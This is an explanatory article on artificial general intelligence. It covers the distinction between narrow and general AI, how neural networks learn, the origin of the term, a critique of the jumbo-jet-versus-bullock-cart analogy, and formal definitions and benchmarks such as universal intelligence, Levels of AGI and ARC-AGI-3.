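# Artificial general intelligence and the claim that very large neural networks could far exceed human ability

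## What narrow AI, general AI and neural networks are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't built for. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs one task or a small family of tasks and which engineers would have to rebuild or retrain before it could do anything else. Definitions of AGI differ on how wide the range of tasks must be and how well the system must perform them. A popular claim about AGI is that very large, robust and intricate neural networks will learn on their own, surpass people and vastly outperform narrow AI.

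### A chess machine, a protein predictor and a language model

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took a chess position and chose a move by searching a vast number of continuations and scoring the resulting positions with a formula its engineers had tuned for chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds. Bergmann and Downie (2024) rank it above all human scientists at that task in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a guide for IBM.

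The two systems work very differently. AlphaFold is a neural network that got its settings from training on known protein structures, while people wrote most of Deep Blue by hand. Narrow AI can therefore be built with new or old technology. Both systems are narrow because they can't take in other kinds of questions. AlphaFold can't suggest a chess move, for example, because it has no input for a chessboard and its training contained no chess.

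A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Because it takes in text and produces text, a user can give it any task that can be written down. The same model can be asked to translate a letter, look for a fault in a program, explain a tax form and suggest a chess move, without retraining. It will attempt all of these, though it may do some badly and will lose at chess to a specialised program.

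It was fair to describe AI as narrow in 2015. A company that wanted a translator, a spam filter and a speech recogniser trained three systems on separate data, and none of them could use what the others had learned. Bergmann and Downie, whose guide IBM updated in July 2026, still call nearly all current AI "narrow". They argue that even GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, can only do tasks closely related to its main one, predicting the next word, and that such models can't also learn to drive a car.

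The driving example has some force, but the argument relies too heavily on the word "adjacent". In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports the case made by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who grants that next-word prediction is one specific task, just as chess is. But it is an unusual one because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Being able to add, for example, helps in predicting the next figure in a worked sum. If translation, programming and arithmetic all count as adjacent to predicting text, then a system limited to adjacent tasks can still do a wide range of things.

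IEEE's explainer *Artificial general intelligence* describes a narrow system as one that "cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere". The leading language models of 2026 don't fit that description. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scored 62.7% on a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions in words. This doesn't make such a model an AGI, because a system can be too broad to call narrow and still fall short of people in important ways. Even so, the heads of some companies said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

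One shortfall is that ChatGPT does not update its core weights from what users type, as Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) explains. A model can follow a new rule that a user gives it during a conversation, but the conversation does not change the network. A person, by contrast, keeps what they learn from a month in a new job. Many AI systems in daily use, including AlphaFold and chess engines, are still narrow in the full 2015 sense, but that description no longer fits the systems that most people use.

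### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than on hand-written rules. A single unit is enough to show how a network learns.

Suppose the unit has to estimate how long a delivery round will take. It gets two inputs: the distance, in tens of kilometres, and the number of stops. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With starting weights of 0.5 for distance and 0.2 for stops, a round of 20 kilometres with 3 stops gives

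0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 hours.

The van took 2.6 hours, so the estimate was 1 hour short. Training needs a single number, called the loss, to measure how bad the estimate is. A common choice is the square of the error, which here is 1² = 1. A lower loss is better.

Next comes the adjustment. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes: twice the error (estimate minus truth, so −1) times the input belonging to that weight. For the distance weight this is 2 × (−1) × 2 = −4, and for the stops weight 2 × (−1) × 3 = −6. Both rates are negative, which means that raising either weight would lower the loss. The training procedure moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction, say one hundredth of its rate. The weights become 0.54 and 0.26, and the same round now gives

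0.54 × 2 + 0.26 × 3 = 1.86 hours.

That is still wrong by 0.74 hours, but the loss has dropped from 1 to about 0.55. Training repeats this step over a great many examples. The steps are small because a change large enough to fit one delivery perfectly would tend to make the estimates for the others worse.

Practical networks arrange units in layers, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Between layers, each number passes through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, a hundred layers of weighted sums would amount to one weighted sum, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships. Backpropagation then calculates how quickly the error changes with each weight, in one backward pass through the layers, so the adjustment described above works for networks of any size. Nobody decides in advance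 what the units in the middle layers will respond to.

The delivery unit has two parameters, while GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion. A "large" network usually means one with many parameters, though in practice larger networks are also trained on more data and with more compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict how the loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow.

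Language models work on tokens, units of text that average somewhat less than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 25% after "The capital of France is", its loss on that token is 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. Because the text already contains the next token, nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on a large share of what people have ever put online. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

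Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. A system tries actions and receives scores, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. For example, a language model might write ten attempts at a programming problem, two of which pass a set of automatic tests. Such a check is called a verifier, and a proof checker can do the same job for mathematics. The training procedure then makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable and those of the other eight less probable. No person has to write a correct solution, which is why this kind of training matters so much to the popular claim that very large neural networks could far exceed human ability. In board games, a program can earn its scores by playing against copies of itself.

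### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud used the term for "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which could reason with general knowledge and be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems had to be able to replace people but did not have to be conscious. Gubrud also thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability at once, because it would not tire, would have direct access to fast arithmetic and databases, and could be copied without first needing twenty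 years of education.

The term didn't spread from there. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he had worried this title was too provocative, since narrow AI is real AI too, and had e-mailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

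Accounts differ slightly on when the term was coined and who should get credit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, gives 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, gives "2002 or so", and TIME also gives 2002. Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter to the book, recalled in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. The term was in print by August 2002, when Voss (2002) used "AGI" throughout *Essentials of general intelligence* and announced a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, which combined the old title with the new one.

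Goertzel avoided the term "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed rude to their builders, since Deep Blue, for example, played chess well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel (2007) remembered picking up the phrase "narrow AI" from Kurzweil. Pennachin and Goertzel used it in the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra or theorem-proving.

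In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "artificial general intelligence" as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to return the field to its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's research, and points out that many of the narrow projects later helped to advance machine intelligence. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, supports her point, since it came out of work on machine translation in 2017.

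The people who revived the term AGI did not expect it to come from size alone. Pennachin and Goertzel favoured an "integrative" design that would combine several kinds of AI in one framework, though they accepted that methods unrelated to anything in their book might succeed instead. Voss believed that the hardware of 2002 was already adequate, given the right design. People who make the popular claim assume a link between AGI and very large neural networks, but that link was made later.

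### Generality and level

How many kinds of task a system can do is one matter, and how well it does them is another. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. The first large language models were the other way round: Musser describes them as barely articulate, and yet general. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built this distinction into *Levels of AGI* (2023), which sorts systems into narrow and general and then grades each on a ladder that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, summarised where things stood that year. AlphaFold and the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish were superhuman and narrow, ChatGPT was general and merely emerging, and the box for superhuman general systems was empty. (The calculator, oddly, sits at the bottom of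 this ladder, because the scheme doesn't count it as AI at all.)

Making a system more general can make it worse at any one task. Voss argued that Deep Blue would never have become champion if its designers had also made it learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose patients, all other things being equal. That is hard to dispute when effort and computing power are fixed, and chess engines still beat language models at chess. But these resources have grown, and a general system with far more of them can overtake an older specialized one. Voss's argument therefore counts more against general systems built with limited resources than against general systems as such.

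It is also doubtful that any intelligence is fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence "is not all that general", since much of it serves vision, movement and social life, and people rely on slow tools such as mathematics for the rest. The psychologist Alison Gopnik went further, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or people because different abilities trade off against one another. Even if most of this is right, "general" can still be used to mean broad by human standards, which is a matter of degree.

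A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms the best people in nearly all intellectual fields. A machine with the breadth and ability of an ordinary adult would count as an AGI on many definitions, but Bergmann and Downie say explicitly that it would not be a superintelligence. Goertzel and other early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they considered the human level "an arbitrary point" with nothing special to stop progress there. More recently, people have blurred the distinction. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul.

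### The steps of the claim

The claim about very large networks also conflates range of ability with level of ability. According to the claim, size makes a system both general rather than narrow and far more capable than humans. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and became far better than human players, but it plays only board games. Language models became broad by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. The claim holds only if five things are true of the same system.

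1. Larger networks become more general. A bigger network must get better at a wider range of tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training, and not just lower its loss on more of the same.

2. Networks can learn without human examples. "Learning on their own" is ambiguous here. It can mean learning without labelled answers, which language models already do when they predict text. It can mean learning with no human material at all, as AlphaZero did, or continuing to learn after release with no engineer involved.

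3. Networks can outdo people. A system that trains on human work might have human work as its ceiling, so this step needs some account of how it gets past its teachers.

4. They can do so by a wide margin. A program that is slightly better than the best mathematician would satisfy the previous step and still be nothing like a jet beside a cart. Whether there is that much room above the human level may also depend on the task, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly.

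5. They are robust, meaning that their performance holds up when inputs are unusual, altered or chosen by an opponent. High average scores don't settle this. Mitchell describes Tesla drivers whose cars kept braking at the same spot on a highway, where there turned out to be a billboard with a picture of a police officer holding up a stop sign.

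## The comparison of a jumbo jet with a bullock cart

In a popular comparison, AGI is to narrow AI as a jumbo jet is to a bullock cart. This implies that AGI will vastly outperform narrow AI, work on a different principle, and replace it. Any of these could be true without the others.

### The size of the gap

A bullock cart travels at 3 to 4 km/h, a slow walking pace. A jumbo jet such as the Boeing 747 cruises at about 900 km/h. If the cart does 3.6 km/h, the jet is

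900 ÷ 3.6 = 250 times as fast.

Other measures give very different factors. A cart might carry one tonne, and the freight version of the 747 carries about 110. Multiplying load by speed gives 3.6 tonne-kilometres an hour for the cart and 99,000 for the jet, a factor of 27,500. On short trips, though, the cart can arrive first. If driving cargo to and from the airports, loading it and unloading it takes four hours in total, the cart is faster for any trip shorter than about 14 km, the distance it covers in that time.

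Each of these figures is exact for its own measure, because speed and weight have agreed scales that start at zero. Most intellectual abilities have no such scale, and even chess, which has a good one, doesn't allow statements like "250 times better". Chess players get Elo ratings, and the difference D between two ratings predicts the weaker player's average score per game:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

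A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2% of the available points. But a player rated 3,500 isn't 1.25 times as good as one rated 2,800, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change that ratio without changing any prediction. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about intelligence as a whole, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts at all.

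The time needed to solve a problem does give a ratio. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models went from grade-school arithmetic to the Navier-Stokes problem in three years. Mathematicians had failed since the 1930s to solve this problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids, and the models solved it in 88 hours. Ninety years is roughly 9,000 times as long as 88 hours, a much larger ratio than that of a jet's speed to a bullock cart's. The ratio is a poor measure of ability, though, because nobody worked on the problem around the clock for ninety years, and a model trained on published mathematics starts from what those people found out. The case does show that a very large gap can open quickly in one field. Mukunda is wary of projecting the trend forward, arguing that learning more gets harder the more one already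 knows.

### The jet is the narrower vehicle

A 747 needs a runway about three kilometres long, a trained crew and some ten tonnes of fuel for every hour in the air. Unlike the jet, a bullock cart can go down a village lane, stop at a field to pick up hay, and be pulled by animals fed on grass. It can also carry people, timber or grain without conversion. If "general" means able to handle many different jobs in many different places, the cart is arguably more general than the jet.

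The comparison illustrates superior power much better than generality. A chess engine resembles the jet more closely than a language model does. A vehicle that represented AGI would have to beat the cart in the lane and the field as well as over the ocean, and no such vehicle exists.

### New principles and steady improvement

People had wheeled wagons by about 3300 BC, and for some five thousand years they relied on animals to pull them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 48 km/h through the air. The DC-3, a propeller airliner of the 1930s, cruised at about 330 km/h, and the 747 entered service in 1970 at about 900. The factor of 250 therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

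| Step | Speed in km/h | Factor | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart to first aeroplane | 3.6 to 48 | 13 | Wings and a petrol engine in place of wheels and oxen |
| First aeroplane to DC-3 | 48 to 330 | 7 | Better engines, propellers and airframes |
| DC-3 to 747 | 330 to 900 | 2.7 | Jet engines in place of piston engines |

Both kinds of progress mattered. No amount of work on carts would have produced an aircraft, but the first aircraft was slower than the fast trains of its day, and it took decades of ordinary engineering to make flight useful. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and airliners in 2026 cruise no faster than the 747 did in 1970. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor.

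The clearest change of principle in AI was from rules written by people to weights adjusted by training. That change happened within narrow AI, between Deep Blue and AlphaFold. Language models brought no comparable change, since they learn in the same basic way as AlphaFold and differ mainly in scale and in the breadth of their training material. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many, with nearly the same design. This progress looks more like the development of the Wright brothers' aeroplane into the DC-3 than like the change from carts to aircraft.

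The comparison is awkward for the popular claim, because if AGI arrives through larger networks, it will be like a bigger aeroplane rather than a new kind of vehicle. People who expect a change as deep as the one from cart to jet should, if anything, doubt that size alone will bring it about.

A large gap in ability doesn't need a change of principle. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the rating of the best chess program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. It found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and the most notable one, in 2008, was worth four. Over that period programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them easily, by fairly regular steps and without becoming any less narrow.

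### Brooks's aeroplanes and the Moon

Aviation analogies can also support the opposite conclusion. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a 2020 post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects deep learning to transform the world, as aircraft did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of better aeroplanes will not get there, because the trip takes rockets, which rely on "a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

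Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity and the speed needed to reach orbit both grow in proportion to diameter. The fuel requirement grows much faster. Ignoring air resistance and staging, doubling the required speed squares the ratio between a rocket's mass with fuel and its mass without, so a ratio of 15 to 1 would become 225 to 1. Chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit from a planet twice as wide as Earth, and two hundred years ago nobody knew enough chemistry and physics to say whether they could do it from Earth. Researchers today might be similarly unable to say how difficult human-level AI is.

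This analogy allows for something the jet and cart leave out, that a technology can improve enormously and still be unable to reach a particular goal. But aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because wings need air to push against and jet engines need oxygen to burn their fuel, and both run out on the way up. The analogy doesn't identify anything that runs out in the same way for neural networks. It will seem apt to people who already believe that such an obstacle exists, but the case for the obstacle has to come from elsewhere. Brooks acknowledges this: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works."

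A reader replied to Brooks that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while much useful technology lies between current AI and the human level. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people thought that the molecules of living things required a vital force until chemists learned to make them one after another. Progress since 2020 supports the reader's point about useful technology. The system that solved the Navier-Stokes problem may or may not be a step towards human-level intelligence, but it is far more capable than the AI of 2020 and can do things that no person had managed.

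### Wheat and horses

Another rival comparison likens AI to crops and domesticated animals because of how it is made. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, defines technology as whatever humans have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. Ruby groups AI with crops and animals, although it looks as though it belongs with built technologies such as cars and dishwashers, in which every part has a purpose an engineer could explain. You On AI Field Guide's *Grown, Not Crafted* credits the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the similar idea that an engineer works from a blueprint, while a farmer provides soil, water and sunlight and then sees what comes up.

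Training a network does resemble this, since nobody chooses the weights one by one. Breeders likewise got faster horses by selecting for speed, long before anyone knew which genes were responsible.

On this view, the popular comparison has the vehicles the wrong way round. Engineers specified all of a 747's parts, about six million of them, whereas a bullock grows. In this respect Deep Blue, with its hand-tuned formula, is more like the jet, and a large language model is more like the bullock. The difference matters for the claim that large networks will be robust. Airliners are safe partly because engineers can calculate the load on a part, test it until it breaks and trace an accident back to it. Being large and intricate does not make a network reliable in that way.

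The farming comparison has limits too. A developer can copy a network exactly, read every number in it, and run it again on the same input with one number changed, none of which a farmer can do with a horse. Although every number can be read, a network is hard to understand because it has a great many of them and no single one means much alone.

### Replacement, and what people can foresee

Jumbo jets took passengers from ocean liners, not work from bullock carts, which farmers still use where motor vehicles cost too much or the roads are too bad for them. Tractors did replace working animals on many farms, but only gradually, as many changes that each looked small made them more versatile. Early tractors could do only part of a horse's work. Better air and oil filters made them last longer, the three-point hitch with hydraulic lift made them handier, and rubber tyres let farmers use them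 for hauling and on fields that lay far apart.

General AI systems could similarly displace narrow ones, though not necessarily all of them. Chess engines and protein predictors remain useful alongside language models because they do their one job better or with less computing power. A general system can also run a narrow program when it needs one, just as an air-freight company uses vans to carry parcels the last few kilometres.

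Electricity illustrates generality better than any vehicle does, because one supply runs lamps, motors and telephones. It also doesn't imply a contest between an old machine and a new one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a technology that is transformative and general-purpose but still "normal". They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. The comparison with electricity omits that AI systems can pursue a task through many steps on their own, which no power supply does.

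Tow (2026), in *What Do You Think About AI?*, draws a different lesson from electricity. An intelligent observer in 1880 could look at Edison's lamp and predict better lamps, but could not have predicted radio. Factories had not yet reorganised around electric motors either. A cart and a jet both carry loads, so anyone who reasons from that comparison will tend to imagine AGI doing today's tasks faster. Tow even doubts that what develops will still be what people now call an AI.

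### What an argument from analogy can establish

An argument from analogy concludes that because two things share some features, they probably share another. It is strong when the shared features produce the further one. Engineers can learn about a full-size wing from a small model in a wind tunnel because the same equations govern the air around both, and they know which quantities to match. Nothing like this links jets to AGI. A jet is fast because of its thrust, its low drag and the thin air at ten kilometres, and none of these has a known counterpart in a neural network. The main similarity between the jet and AGI is that each comes later than something else. Most later technologies are not 250 times better than what they follow, as the airliners that came after the 747 show.

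The comparison also fits any timetable for AGI, whether someone expects it next year or in a thousand years. The jumbo jet came about five thousand years after the first wagons, but only 67 years after the Wright brothers' first flight.

The comparison refutes one objection, that no successor could ever outdo its predecessor by a factor of hundreds, but few informed critics of AGI argue that way.

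Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks such language does damage because the terms people use for AI "actively distort our cognitive understanding" and misdirect public concern. Sinha's opening example is Donald Trump, who told the United Nations in September 2026 that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". The warning is fair for the jet and cart, because the comparison makes a disputed forecast feel like a familiar fact. But people can hardly discuss AI without metaphors ("neural network" is one), and a comparison does less harm when its user says which feature is meant to carry over.

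Aircraft designers could calculate from power, weight and drag how much speed a stronger engine would add, so they had better grounds than analogy for expecting faster planes. AI's closest equivalent is a scaling law, which predicts a network's loss. It takes further argument to show that a lower loss would bring abilities far beyond the human level.

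## How general intelligence is defined and measured

Whether a machine counts as an AGI depends on the tasks it has to do and the people it has to match. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, tell a joke and have a fight. The later "coffee test", which many people credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

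Most definitions since then don't require a body, but they differ widely on how capable a system must be. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and another that reserves the term for an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. A system could meet Marcus's definition and fall far short of the other. According to the AGI Society, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

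### Universal intelligence

The most mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*, and it doesn't mention people. They reduced informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to one idea, that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote that idea as an equation.

In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show and gets a reward when it is right. The best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. For the equation itself, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that every environment has the same maximum. An agent's universal intelligence is then

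Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. A program or a person can fill this role.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate, chance events included.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
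- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights fall very fast as environments take more bits to describe. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Raising the expected reward by 0.1 in the 10-bit environment therefore adds about 100,000 times as much to the score as perfect play in the 30-bit one does.

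Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, and its next value is 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Weighting environments by simplicity gives higher scores to agents that, on average, favour simple patterns.

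Narrow AI scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess but little anywhere else, and chess has a tiny weight because it is a fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each move, has the highest score. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

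No program can calculate Υ, because no program can calculate K. Finding the shortest program that produces a given description would require running all the shorter programs and checking their output. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. A program that is still running might therefore yet produce the right output. This means one can find an upper limit for K but cannot, in general, prove that no shorter program exists. Υ is also a sum over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random instead, and Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

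The weights are open to two objections. First, they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Second, they rely on an appeal to Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal. Without that appeal, it is hard to see why a trivial game should count for so much more than running a hospital. The equation also sets no threshold for "general" or "human-level" intelligence, so even a computable Υ wouldn't settle whether a system is an AGI.

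### Efficiency at learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by how well a system performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (whatever it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and the difficulty of generalising, which increases the more the test differs from the practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a rough version of his formula, in which the speed of skill acquisition is divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

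Suppose two players reach the same standard in a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on an ordinary test, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which treats skill as only the output of intelligence. Chollet distinguishes the two because developers can use enough practice or built-in knowledge to make a system good at any number of tasks without making it able to handle a new one.

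Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet wants general AI measured against people, on the sort of tasks people do and with similar starting knowledge. That makes his definition easier to test, but it scores skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, which are hard to measure. A language model has read more text than a person could in many lifetimes, and nobody has a good way to work out how much of it counts as practice for a particular new game.

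### Percentiles, paid work and ten abilities

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grid grades systems by breadth and by performance compared with people. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The language models of about 2024 reached only "Emerging". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid and specifies that the tasks are non-physical but include learning new skills.

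If "skilled" means skilled at the task in question, even a "Competent" AGI would need a broader range of skills than any person has. It would have to translate as well as the median translator, program as well as the median programmer, and do the same in most other fields.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five grades of breadth instead. The grid also lacks an agreed list of tasks, so two people can use it honestly and put the same model on different levels. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with treating breadth and autonomy explicitly, but finds that it does not specify fully enough how percentiles correspond to levels and has no fixed procedure for revisions.

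OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

Nobody can meet the charter's definition by training a model on test questions, but economic value depends on more than ability. Brock points out that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers the price of translation. A profit threshold is worse, because a firm can earn $100 billion from something nobody would call intelligent. The charter also leaves open whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most pay, and whether physical work counts.

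*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scoring scheme. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

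| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
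| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The total score rose by 30 points in about two years, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero. Typical test items for memory storage are the question "What topic did we discuss yesterday?" and a request to use a formatting standard the user explained earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers cover up such weaknesses with "capability contortions". For example, a model can take in a whole archive of past work at the start of each session, but this takes a lot of computation and breaks down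 once a task has accumulated weeks of material.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. A system could score 90% and still have a crippling form of amnesia. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero. Adding is better when strength in one ability can make up for the lack of another, which is often true for answering a single question but probably not for holding down a job for a year.

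The scheme also assumes that the abilities that matter in people are the ones that matter in machines. Psychologists compiled its list of abilities by studying how people differ. An ability that every healthy person has would not show up as a difference, so it could be missing from the list, and a machine could lack it.

### ARC-AGI-3

The test that came up most in the arguments of September 2026 grew out of Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small, turn-based video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the keys do, guess the goal, and then plan how to reach it over several increasingly difficult levels.

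The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, so that players need little beyond basic ideas about objects, space and simple physics. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the player's number, squared. If the human number is 10 and an AI takes 20 actions, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% for that level. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. Later levels carry more weight, and the foundation stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of actions.

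The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but an average person would not score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The human figure for each level also comes only from the people who finished it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next releases did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* puts GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the comparison table in its *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

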